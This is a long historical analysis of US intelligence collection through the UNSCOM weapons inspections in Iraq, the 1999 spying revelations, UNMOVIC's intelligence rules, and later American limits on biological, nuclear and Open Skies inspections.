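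Saddam also had grounds for his fear. According to CBS News, Ritter claimed in his 1999 book that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. Ritter did not offer proof of everything in the book, and this claim needs corroboration. Even without proof, foreigners' questions about where his guards slept were enough to alarm Saddam. Koblentz also notes that Iraq was intercepting UNSCOM's supposedly secure calls and faxes, and knew by early 1998 at the latest that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israel.

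Fear of espionage may not explain all of Iraq's concealment. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons while appearing to cooperate so that sanctions would end. A government with that plan would have had papers and expertise to hide even if it had no weapons stocks. Ritter's teams saw pictures of many lorries leaving sites before one set of inspections, and the lorries could have carried weapons files, the president's security plans or both.

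Koblentz's explanation fits the years after 1995 well but earlier years badly. It can also be true alongside the other explanations, because Saddam had given the same men both jobs. An inspector stopped at the gate of a Special Republican Guard barracks could not tell which job the guards were doing. Ritter's claim that his teams would have found weapons if the guards had let them in now looks much less likely than it did in 1998.

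### The access rules of 1996 and 1998

Iraq could not openly refuse inspections without risking an attack, so it tried to negotiate limits on them. In June 1996 guards kept UNSCOM out of a site that seemed to contain Scud missiles. Inspectors surrounded it, and Ekéus sought support from Washington. According to Mylroie, the White House did not want a confrontation. Ekéus called off the team and went to Baghdad to get the best terms he could.

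This led to special procedures for places that Iraq called sensitive. The inspectors would wait for a senior Iraqi official, and then only a small party, normally four, would go in. In return, Iraq promised prompt access. UNSCOM's original rules had not provided for this form of managed access. Iraq still blocked another inspection in July. *Disarming Iraq*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, later argued that renegotiated rules like these had weakened the inspections.

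Inspectors made further concessions on the spot. At the headquarters of the General Security Directorate in January 1998, Ritter wanted to open a safe in the director's office. His hosts said this would gravely insult one of the most powerful men in Iraq, and he accepted an alternative, although he suspected a trick. The Iraqis stopped cooperating with his team that night. At the defence ministry in March, he made an Iraqi minister agree that he could send as many people as he liked anywhere in the building, but then chose to stay out of the defence minister's office and to send only three inspectors to another sensitive area.

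The dispute over presidential sites was more serious. Iraq had declared a group of palaces off limits, and in February 1998, as American forces gathered for an attack, Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad to negotiate. The agreement he signed on 23 February opened the sites but required diplomats to accompany the inspectors. Ritter called the arrangement a joke. He said UNSCOM had little interest in the palaces but wanted to see some of the sites' other buildings, which were spread over tens of square kilometres. The procedure gave Iraq at least two days' warning, and its standard plan for clearing out a building took only 15 minutes. Iraq also claimed that Annan had agreed to a single round of visits, which Annan denied.

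Ritter was a harsh critic of Annan, and a less hostile witness might have credited Annan with avoiding a war that month. Still, Ritter's objection to the notice period is strong. The inspectors visited the sites that spring and found them empty. By August Iraq had stopped all surprise inspections.

Neither the limit of four inspectors nor the escort of diplomats could protect Saddam's guards from interception. Those rules affected what people could see inside a building, but the NSA's receivers, installed within weeks of Annan's agreement, picked up the guards' radios from outside. Iraqi units may have suspected that others were listening. American and UN officials told the Post that the units used Arabic code words for individuals and equipment on the air.

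## The hidden listening system, the 1999 revelations and the end of UNSCOM

The public learned about the eavesdropping on Saddam's guards only after the inspectors had left Iraq. Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections on 5 August 1998 and its routine monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the American and British air strikes. The Washington Post had known part of the story for months. In October it described an UNSCOM operation, code-named Shake the Tree, that let the United States watch and listen as Iraq moved banned equipment, but it left out operational details at the US government's request.

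### Three days in January

On 6 January 1999 the Boston Globe and the Washington Post reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The Globe's story came from unnamed American and UN sources, with Ritter and Ekéus speaking on the record. The Post's came mainly from confidants of Kofi Annan. Gellman wrote in *UNSCOM colluded with US* that, according to these confidants, Annan believed he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped Washington listen to the Iraqi leadership's most sensitive communications. One adviser said the UN could not be party to overthrowing one of its members.

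Gellman also quoted a memo that Ekéus gave CIA director John Deutch in September 1996. Ekéus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and still had no access to the data from them. The memo is better evidence than most of what appeared that week, because the man who had approved the eavesdropping wrote it at the time. It also suggests that UNSCOM had trouble getting results from its partners well before the Americans took sole control in 1998.

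The same day, Annan's spokesman, Fred Eckhard, issued the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). It said that Annan had no evidence of any kind, "only rumours", that supervising UNSCOM was the Security Council's job, and that he was not pressing Butler to resign. Butler denied the spying allegations at a news conference that day: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not."

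The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, worded his denial more carefully, saying that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, pointed out that an operation meant to find weapons could also have penetrated Saddam's security apparatus and produced information that Washington used for its own purposes, which Rubin's statement did not rule out.

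Within two days American officials had admitted roughly that. On 7 January the New York Times quoted officials who said that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams, in a passage reproduced in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*. The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* reports that the Wall Street Journal described the NSA's device the same day. By 8 January officials had confirmed the scanners and the 1998 takeover to the Post, and had acknowledged that Washington kept some of the intercepts. Lippman and Gellman noted that officials had until then denied using any intelligence gathered in connection with UNSCOM for American purposes. Officials also now released many of the details they had earlier asked the Post to withhold for national security reasons.

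The administration argued that UNSCOM had asked for the help, that Security Council resolutions called on governments to provide it, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president. A White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq". Another official asked whether the Americans were supposed to ignore anything interesting they happened to pick up.

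This defence defines spying by its purpose, so anything overheard during a search for weapons does not count as spying. That reasonably answers the charge of overhearing too much, but it does little to excuse keeping the material, because a government can discard information it was not looking for. Ritter said his own team did this with information about Saddam's personal safety.

The people who started the story had their own motives. Some of Annan's advisers acknowledged to Gellman that Annan was airing his concerns partly to press Butler to resign in favour of someone Iraq might accept. Rubin blamed the leaks on the 38th floor of the UN building, where Annan had his office. Porter Goss, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, suspected an effort "to gut UNSCOM" and put something weaker in its place. This is reason to treat the first reports with caution, but the American officials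 who confirmed their central claims had no wish to help Annan's staff.

Annan's own position is harder to determine. A source with access to his staff told Lippman and Goshko that both Annan and the administration were fudging, since Annan wanted Butler gone but could not risk a breach with Washington. His position softened, however. On 18 January one of his senior aides, Ruggie (1999), wrote in *Kofi Annan's Goals on Iraq* that the UN did not yet know the full truth about UNSCOM's part in gathering intelligence, conceding much more than "only rumours".

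### The antennas in the camera network

On 2 March the Post reported a second operation. UNSCOM had video cameras in Iraqi installations, and in 1996 it installed new equipment to send their pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the summary in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Americans who installed and maintained this equipment were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in it. At least two other technicians, whom the US government lent to UNSCOM to run the cameras, worked for the CIA.

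The antennas intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their infantry and armoured forces in the field. The additions probably did not look out of place, because a radio link needs an antenna and a power supply anyway. The operation lasted three years. The Post reported that UNSCOM neither authorised it nor benefited from it.

The Post attributed its account to US government employees and documents describing the classified operation, according to its opening sentence as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. No American official publicly confirmed the account. White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had kept this from UNSCOM. He said everything the United States did was to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment of its weapons.

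That is difficult to reconcile with the reported targets. An inspector would have learned little about the security units that hid weapons from the communications of ordinary field forces, but an air force planning to fight those forces would have found them useful. Leavy also said that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used towards changing the Iraqi regime, but this would not cover intelligence gathered for other reasons.

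Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing about the camera operation. Their denials are easier to believe than Butler's denial in January, because the Post's sources also said that UNSCOM did not know. Ekéus may have had this operation in mind when he later complained of clumsy "extracurricular" uses of listening systems during the inspections.

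### How the two operations differed

Springer wrote that the operations differed in two critical ways, in whether UNSCOM knew about them and whether the information related to its mandate. The table lists the reported facts and combines the scanners of 1996 and 1997 with the NSA's receivers of 1998.

| | Scanners and receivers, 1996–1998 | Antennas in the camera network, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
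| Who approved it | Ekéus in 1996. Butler approved the change in 1998, according to Ritter. | American intelligence. Nobody at UNSCOM, according to the Post. |
| Who knew | The two chairmen, a few UNSCOM staff, and the American, British and Israeli services that helped | Reportedly only the Americans. Annan, Butler and Ekéus denied any knowledge. |
| What it collected | Coded radio traffic of the units that guarded Saddam and hid weapons | Microwave traffic between army commanders and their forces |
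| Who received it | At first Britain, Israel and the United States, which decoded it for UNSCOM. From 1998 the NSA, which passed extracts to Butler and his deputy. | American intelligence. UNSCOM received nothing, according to the Post. |
| Official confirmation | Yes, in January 1999, mostly from officials who did not give their names | None. The White House declined to comment directly. |

UNSCOM itself began the scanner operation to find weapons, and it is debatable whether the Security Council's resolutions allowed it. If the Post's account is right, the camera operation used the inspections as cover for secret intelligence collection, which no reading of the resolutions would justify. But the evidence for this more serious charge is weaker because it depends on people and documents that outsiders could not examine.

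The camera operation may also have been the more damaging one for later inspectorates, because many of them will want to leave cameras behind, while few will carry radio scanners. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001) drew lessons for other treaties from about three years as a British commissioner of UNSCOM. One was that a state under inspection can credibly claim that foreign monitoring technology is rigged against it. The two sides in the test-ban talks had the same worry about sealed seismic stations, and Iraq could now point to a reported example.

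### The December air strikes

The most serious accusation was that UNSCOM's information had helped the United States and Britain choose what to bomb in December 1998. Lynch noted that several targets were organisations UNSCOM had been investigating, including the Special Security Organization and the headquarters of the Republican Guard and of Iraqi intelligence. Bombs also destroyed the home of Abid Hamid Mahmoud, who ran the concealment of weapons and Saddam's personal security. Ritter described him as one of only three people who knew where Saddam spent the night.

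The overlap is suggestive, but anyone trying to weaken Saddam's hold on power would have picked most of these targets without UNSCOM's help, and American intelligence had many other sources on Iraq. Arms Control Today's summary of the January reports said the information helped Washington target the regime, but Lynch had left open whether it did.

William Arkin's finding about the target folders is more specific, but it concerns the inspectors' ordinary files. The NSA's receivers had picked up details that could have helped planners choose targets, but no official inquiry seems to have established whether anyone used them. Ruggie wrote that the UN could not condone any use of UNSCOM's data to select targets or help overthrow the Iraqi government.

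It is also uncertain when the listening stopped. TIME reported that the UN's departing staff took the receivers out in their baggage so that the Iraqis would never find them. Lippman and Gellman saw indications that the monitoring continued after the strikes, and Lynch's sources believed it had. Both accounts could be right, because the United States had other ways of listening to Iraq.

### How much the revelations had to do with UNSCOM's end

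UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. In a 2002 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace collection, Joseph Cirincione argued that UNSCOM's special relationship with Washington and its reported involvement in espionage lost it the Council's support and brought about its end. Ekéus gave a different explanation in a March 2000 interview. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British Iraq Inquiry into the 2003 war, he called political problems in the Council "the single, dominant and only reason" for UNSCOM's failure.

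The order of events mostly supports Ekéus, although he had approved the first eavesdropping and so had a reason to look elsewhere for the cause. Crossette (1999) recounts in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that the Council was already splitting in the autumn of 1997, when Russia and France began to press for an end to the active search for weapons. Iraq stopped the inspections in August 1998. After the December bombing it said UNSCOM could return only with a new leader and structure, and in the week of the revelations it ruled out inspections of any kind.

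Iraq had also accused UNSCOM of spying for years before the American newspaper reports. The revelations showed that part of the accusation was true, but not that the search for weapons had been a pretext. By then, UNSCOM had destroyed much of what it was looking for.

The reports still harmed UNSCOM at the Security Council. Russia and China had called for Butler's replacement since the air strikes, and on 6 January the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody could trust him. France wanted a new inspection system that did not rely on officials lent by governments, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Iraq: U.S., UN Deny New Spying Charges* (1999). On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term after June. Butler would have had few supporters on the Council even without the spying reports, but they made it much harder to argue that replacing him would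 be enough.

Britain, which had helped to decode the first tapes, then led the effort to replace UNSCOM. In April 1999 it and the Netherlands proposed a resolution to create a new inspection body, according to a minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1999). Ekéus later told the Iraq Inquiry that Britain and its foreign secretary, Robin Cook, had "enforced the dissolution" despite American doubts. The draft resolution gives his claim some support, although Britain may simply have concluded that inspectors would never get back into Iraq under the UNSCOM name.

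The revelations probably hastened UNSCOM's end without being its main cause. Iraq had shut the inspectors out, and the Council was too divided to make Iraq readmit them. The revelations had a clearer effect on the design of UNSCOM's successor.

### The Amorim panel's advice

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to recommend how inspections might resume. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, including Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

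The panel's report, published with Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, did not discuss the press reports about spying. Several of its recommendations nevertheless read like a response to them:

- The UN should employ inspectors directly wherever it could and limit its use of "cost-free" personnel, whose own governments pay them.
- It should set specifications for all monitoring equipment in Iraq, including the power units, make sure that qualified people maintained it, and buy new technology independently.
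- It should do more scientific analysis in-house and be able to draw its own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures.
- Its relationship with intelligence providers should be "one-way only", though some dialogue might be necessary to clarify what they had supplied.
- Nobody should use the monitoring system for any purpose outside the Council's resolutions.

The panel also suggested that a reorganised commission could hear Iraq's complaints about how inspectors behaved. Although it found that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes, it recommended a system "if anything, more intrusive" than the old one. The State Department welcomed this part of the report, according to the Acronym Institute.

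The advice on staff addressed a weakness that UNSCOM's leaders had known about and accepted. Crossette reported that UNSCOM could not check the backgrounds of the experts governments lent it and saw no special reason to. Duelfer told her that he asked governments for people with the right skills and did not care where they came from. "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts," he said. Until about 1997, UNSCOM also had no UN budget and relied on contributions, especially from Washington.

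Putting inspectors on the UN payroll makes it clearer whom they answer to and gives an inspectorate grounds for dismissing anyone who reports to somebody else. It does not stop an intelligence service from secretly recruiting a UN employee, the method Edward O'Malley had told the Senate he would use at the OPCW. The less noticed advice on equipment might have done more to prevent the camera operation. Hiding an antenna in a radio link is much harder when the UN has bought the link, knows what should be inside it and sends its own people to repair it.

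### UNMOVIC and the one-way rule

The Council argued for most of a year before it passed Resolution 1284 in December 1999. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, China and France were among the four members that abstained, and Iraq rejected the resolution.

Annan nominated Ekéus to run UNMOVIC. Russian diplomats objected that Baghdad would not accept him and suggested that his ties to UNSCOM made him a poor candidate, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The job went instead to Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and diplomat who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, according to SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. The few people who remained from UNSCOM had to apply for their jobs like everyone else.

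Blix explained his approach to intelligence in *Anticipating Inspections*, an interview published in Arms Control Today in 2000. He wanted governments' information because defectors go to governments, not to inspectors. One specialist would receive and critically assess all of it, and only that specialist and Blix would have the right to see everything. The government that supplied the information would decide whether anyone else could see it and whether inspectors could act on it. "We are not in the intelligence-trading business," Blix said, and UNMOVIC would give governments nothing in return.

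He promised to throw out anyone he found working for a second employer. He said UNMOVIC's mandate was to look for banned weapons, not for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft artillery. He had not investigated what UNSCOM did and saw no need to. He described his rules as the ones he had followed at the IAEA.

Several people who wanted inspections to succeed thought the one-way rule was a mistake. In an undated commentary, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that many of the best inspections of the 1990s had depended on inspectors and governments exchanging information. For example, a government might tell inspectors that a particular machine had reached Iraq. If the inspectors reported back whether they had found it, the government could judge whether its source was reliable, send better information next time and perhaps prosecute the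 exporter. The institute distinguished this from spying, which it defined as using inspections for intelligence missions outside the inspectors' mandate.

Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar case in the 2002 collection. She wrote that intelligence agencies would not keep supplying information without hearing how accurate and useful it had been. Ekéus agreed that feedback was essential and wanted each government's exchange with the inspectors kept secret from the other governments. He also thought the head of intelligence should come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because Washington trusted their services. Such an appointment would probably have brought in more information, but it would also have confirmed Iraq's existing belief about whom the inspectors worked for.

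The two sides were closer than the phrase "one-way" suggests. The Amorim panel allowed for some dialogue, and Blix accepted that he might have to tell intelligence services what interested him. UNMOVIC also had to report its findings to the Security Council, so a government on the Council would eventually learn some of the results, at the same time as its rivals.

The remaining dispute was over whether inspectors should privately tell one government what they had found at a site it had sent them to. The critics are right that this helps the next inspection. But an inspector who reports that a building contained no missile parts may also have to say what it did contain. An analyst can use that answer to check a source, and a military planner can use it just as easily to target the building if it is a barracks of the president's guard.

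The one-way rule would not have stopped the hidden antennas, because the Americans who installed them did not need UNSCOM to pass them information. It protects better against the military use of inspection files that Arkin described.

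## American refusals and exemptions after 1999

After 1999, the United States repeatedly limited foreign access to its own territory. In 2001 it rejected a plan for biological inspections. In 2004 the Senate approved wider nuclear inspections, but the government kept the right to turn inspectors away. In 2020 the United States left a treaty that let Russian aircraft photograph its territory. All three decisions came after Time's *Spies Will Be Spies* and other reports had exposed American spying through UNSCOM. Having used inspections to spy, the United States may well have expected other countries to do the same.

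### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, negotiators in the Ad Hoc Group tried to add inspections through a supplementary agreement, or protocol. By 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

Under Toth's text, each member would declare each year its biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, work with listed germs and toxins, and some of its production plants. International staff would visit a few declared sites, chosen at random. No country would receive more than seven of these visits a year, each lasting at most two days with a team of no more than four (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*). A member could also request an investigation of a suspected site, declared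 or not, or of a suspicious outbreak of disease.

Ambassador Donald Mahley had represented the United States in the talks under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. On 25 July 2001 he told the other delegations that Washington would not support the text and that redrafting could not fix it. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he warned that the text "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

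Biological companies' business secrets were harder to protect than those of chemical companies. Roger Majak of the Commerce Department explained why at a September 2000 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). In a chemical plant, the secret is often one catalyst or technique, which the company can keep from inspectors fairly easily. In a biological plant, it may be in the genes of a living organism, and anyone who leaves with a sample can grow more of it. Majak said sampling was therefore out of the question. Mahley added in 2001 that even a plant's capacity or the arrangement of its equipment could be valuable to a competitor. A company would have to cover up a great deal, could never be sure what the inspectors had inferred, and might look guilty for hiding so much.

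Susan Koch, a Defense Department official, described her department's own two concerns at the same hearing. Inspectors might see unrelated defence work at the same site, for example at a national laboratory, or learn where American biodefence was weak. Mahley gave an example of the second danger to the U.S. House of Representatives on 10 July 2001. One declaration would identify a site as a biodefence facility, and another would show which listed germs it worked with. An attacker who combined the two would know which germs the United States was preparing for and could choose a different one.

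The declarations alone would be enough for this to happen, even if nobody visited the site, and an FBI escort could not prevent it.

Mahley was also worried about the inspectors. Congressman John Tierney said one American concern was that spies could get onto inspection teams to steal drug companies' secrets, and Mahley agreed that the text had not dealt with it.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

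Toth's text offered a host considerable protection. During a random visit, the host would decide what the team could see, and the team could take no samples. States could leave some biodefence facilities out of their declarations. Any request for an investigation would have to pass a vote of the members. Ambassador James Leonard, who had negotiated the original convention, thought this would stop frivolous accusations. Mahley acknowledged these protections but wanted them to apply to every kind of on-site activity. He had told Congress in 2000 that managed access was one of the good lessons of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

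Pearson and colleagues, three British academics who supported the protocol, made the most effective reply to Mahley by quoting his own written testimony of September 2000. Mahley had said that chemical inspections had shown the United States could meet its obligations "without sacrificing sensitive national security or commercial proprietary information". He was confident that it could protect its biological sites equally well by the time a protocol took effect.

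The record up to then supported him. Koch counted about 270 inspections and tours of duty by resident monitors at Defense Department sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. As far as her department knew, none had disclosed anything sensitive. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had visited the first seven companies to be inspected. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, though Brock stressed that this was a very small sample.

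Other countries had also rehearsed the biological visits. Pearson and colleagues list 11 reports of trials, including two at biodefence sites in Spain and Australia, and say the trials showed minimal risk. In the United States, the Defense Department had tried a visit to a vaccine facility in 1995, but Mahley said there had been no official trial at an American drug company, because publishing the results would have revealed too much to its competitors. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, told the House that White House staff had tried to suppress the results of American mock inspections. Mahley neither confirmed nor flatly denied this, but he said that trials at government facilities had shown how hard it was to determine the purpose of biological work from a visit.

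Pearson and colleagues also pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes about 22,000 inspections a year, so seven more visits would hardly burden American industry. That is a fair response to complaints about cost, but it does little to address the fear of espionage, because FDA inspectors work for the American government.

Mahley's confidence in 2000 is hard to reconcile with his warning ten months later. He could have replied that he had been describing the protocol Washington hoped to get, and that chemical inspections were an imperfect guide to biological ones. But the visits in Toth's text were much less intrusive than the chemical inspections that American sites had already undergone safely.

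### A small risk for no benefit

Mahley's answers to reporters on the day of the rejection suggest that the United States saw almost no benefit in the protocol, so even a small risk of losing secrets was too much. In the transcript, USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he declined to say that the United States would give away more information than it received. He objected that the information it received would not help it judge whether other countries were complying.

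His State Department colleague Edward Lacey had explained this low opinion of the benefit at the July hearing. A militarily useful chemical arsenal takes many tons of poison, but a comparable biological one takes only pounds, which a violator could make in a small space in an ordinary building. Breweries and yoghurt makers have equipment that could be misused, so no government could declare every relevant site. A violator could clean up before a visit or work at an undeclared site. As a last resort, it could use managed access to keep inspectors away from any remaining evidence.

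Leonard agreed that the protocol could not reliably catch violators, but he thought it would still deter some governments, because a violator could never be certain that the clean-up had been thorough or that a defector would not talk. Hostile governments also tended to believe that the United States knew everything, and he was happy for them to keep believing it.

Mahley had made much the same case himself in September 2000, saying that hosts with a cover story tended to let something slip when people came to the site and asked questions. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, summed up his testimony as meaning the protocol wouldn't do much but was better than nothing, and had the record note that Mahley nodded.

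By the time Mahley spoke in Geneva, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had supported Toth's text as the basis for an agreement. The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). They might have failed even without the U.S. rejection. Some governments wanted the protocol to weaken the export controls that kept biological equipment from them, and Mahley thought this made an acceptable agreement unlikely. One delegation had just asked to remove every reference to confidential business information from the text.

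### The Additional Protocol and the right to say no

The United States could accept nuclear inspections much more easily, because it could write its own exceptions. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it has no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to admit the IAEA. But President Johnson promised in 1967 to accept the same inspections as other countries, except where they touched the weapons programme. The promise helped win over countries such as Germany and Japan, which did not want their nuclear industries to bear costs and risks that American companies escaped.

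After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on a nuclear weapon, sometimes very close to sites the IAEA was already visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA much more, including details of its uranium mining, research and production of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places the state has not declared and can take environmental samples.

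The United States signed its version of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol in June 1998. It copied the standard text and added two provisions, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) describes. The first, a national security exclusion, lets the United States decline to apply the protocol where doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The second lets it use managed access on national security grounds, whereas other countries can manage access only for safety and physical security, to keep weapons know-how from spreading, or to protect commercial secrets.

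The Arms Control Association noted that Washington has "sole discretion" over when to use the exclusion. Reagan's negotiators had once wanted inspections "any time, anywhere", but Arms Control Today quoted Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, as saying that the exclusion let the United States leave things out of its declarations and "deny access to IAEA inspectors anytime, anyplace".

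Esper meant his remark to reassure people who were worried about the agreement. The executive branch had no need to oppose inspections it could always refuse, and it told the IAEA that it intended to make "full and repeated use" of both provisions. Bush (2002, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*) also cited the provisions when he told the Senate why he was confident in the agreement.

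### The Senate's conditions and the wait until 2009

The Senate gave its approval on 31 March 2004, with two conditions and eight understandings. The first condition in the Senate resolution required the president to promise Congress, before ratifying, that within 180 days of ratification the government would have rules in force for using the exclusion and proper arrangements for managed access. The first American declaration would be due at about the same time, so officials would need to know by then what to leave out of it.

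To prepare the sites, the staff of the National Security Council led a group that included the Defense, Energy, Commerce and Justice Departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the CIA. Its tasks included readying places with defence programmes and contacting companies that might have to report to the IAEA or admit its inspectors. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had the most practice. Brooks (2004), in *Oral Statement by Linton Brooks*, told the senators that the department had long experience of receiving the IAEA while protecting national security. That experience had been fairly comfortable, however, because since 1993 the IAEA had inspected American sites only at Washington's request, to monitor nuclear material the military no longer needed.

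The United States ratified the Additional Protocol more than four years after the Senate's vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*, and the agreement entered into force in 2009. By then, the United States had spent over a decade preparing for inspections that its officials did not expect. Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the administration had rated the likelihood of an inspection under the new rules as "very low".

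Although the host can refuse any inspection, the State Department's Susan Burk said the agreement had a "political purpose", which was to show American support for the inspection system. The Foreign Relations Committee added that the IAEA had little to discover in a country known to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors look for a secret bomb programme, and the American one is legal under the treaty.

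These are good answers, and they make the nuclear exclusion easier to defend than the 1998 law that lets the president refuse chemical inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow such refusals, whereas the IAEA's board approved the nuclear exclusion in advance. A state without nuclear weapons would also struggle to cite the exclusion as a precedent, because it has promised not to have a weapons programme to protect. It might still resent having to admit inspectors to the kind of site that the United States can close to them.

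The exclusion has another counterintelligence advantage over a refusal at the gate. Leaving a site out of a declaration draws much less attention to it than turning inspectors away, which reveals that something important is inside.

### Russian cameras over the United States

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, allowed no such exemption. It let its 34 members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces and activities. A host had to open all of its territory and could reject a flight plan only for safety reasons, so it could not declare a missile base off limits.

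The treaty protected the host mainly by controlling the equipment. Before a country could use a new sensor, the other members had at least 120 days to study its technical data and see a demonstration, according to Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016). Officials from the observed country flew on board during each mission. The pictures were unclassified, and the host and the other members could obtain them (Heritage Foundation, 2020). Unlike a country photographed by a foreign spy satellite, the host therefore knew the route and the cameras and could see exactly what the visitors had photographed.

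American military leaders became uneasy when Russia began to replace film with digital sensors. In February 2015, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, told Congress that the Open Skies Treaty "was designed for a different era" and offered to say more in a closed hearing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* (2015). Russia submitted its technical data for a digital sensor on its Tu-154 aircraft on 22 February 2016.

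Brookings' *The Case for Open Skies* quotes two warnings that followed within ten days. Admiral Cecil Haney, head of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, was concerned that another country could "learn more about our overall critical infrastructure". On 2 March Stewart said that digital techniques let Russia collect "incredible foundational intelligence" and that he would "love to deny" Russia the flights.

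The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the Open Skies Treaty, pointed out that the new digital sensors had the same resolution limit as the old cameras. They could show details down to about 30 centimetres, while anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres. The United States was also seeking digital sensors for its own Open Skies aircraft.

Aircraft and digital sensors have advantages besides resolution, though. An aircraft can fly below the clouds on a route its owner chooses, and analysts can sort and compare digital pictures much faster than film. Stewart may have had these advantages in mind, but he saved his detailed reasons for closed sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new sensors added.

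Military officers also disagreed about the sensors. The Federation of American Scientists reported that, when asked whether the sensors were a significant worry for nuclear forces, the Air Force general in charge of bombers and land-based missiles told Congress they were a problem, while a Navy admiral said they were not. Haney seems to have been calmer than his quoted remarks suggest. Inside Defense described him as "unflappable" while members of Congress worried about the Russian request.

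### Leaving Open Skies

The argument from commercial satellites could also be used against the treaty. If good pictures were for sale, neither Russia nor the United States gained much from flying over the other. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Dunford*, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found it "compelling" in 2017 that Russia benefited more from the flights because American satellites were better. But this comparison leaves out the treaty's other members, many of which had no such satellites and depended on the flights for pictures of Russian forces that they could discuss openly.

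Russia also limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed region on the Baltic, and kept flights away from Chechnya and from its border with Georgia. In June 2017 the United States declared that Russia was violating the treaty.

President Trump's administration gave notice in May 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and the United States left that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russian violations as the main reason. He added that Moscow appeared to be using the pictures to plan strikes on infrastructure, which was close to what Haney and Stewart had feared. Cost was another reason, since replacing the two ageing American aircraft and their cameras would have required about $250 million. Russia left the following year.

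Fear of Russian intelligence collection clearly contributed to the withdrawal, but it probably would not have been enough without the violations. The flights had continued for more than four years after the warnings of 2016, and Russia's cameras were within the limits that every member had agreed to.

### Did the UNSCOM affair make a difference?

There is little direct evidence that the UNSCOM revelations influenced the American refusals. Mahley did not mention UNSCOM in his July 2001 statement or at his press conference. Several people brought it up at the House hearings of 2000 and 2001, but they drew a lesson about Iraqi cheating.

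Shays came closest to connecting American fears of inspectors with the UNSCOM revelations. In September 2000 he asked how the United States could protect itself from inspections that "some would use to conduct state-sanctioned spying and industrial espionage". A moment later, less than two years after the newspapers had exposed the eavesdropping, he cited UNSCOM only to show how easily Iraq had frustrated the inspectors. At the same hearing Congressman Mark Souder said that recent events, by which he meant a scandal over American nuclear secrets, had shaken industry's trust in the government's ability to keep secrets. He had met UN inspectors just after Iraq expelled them, but what he remembered was how difficult their job had been.

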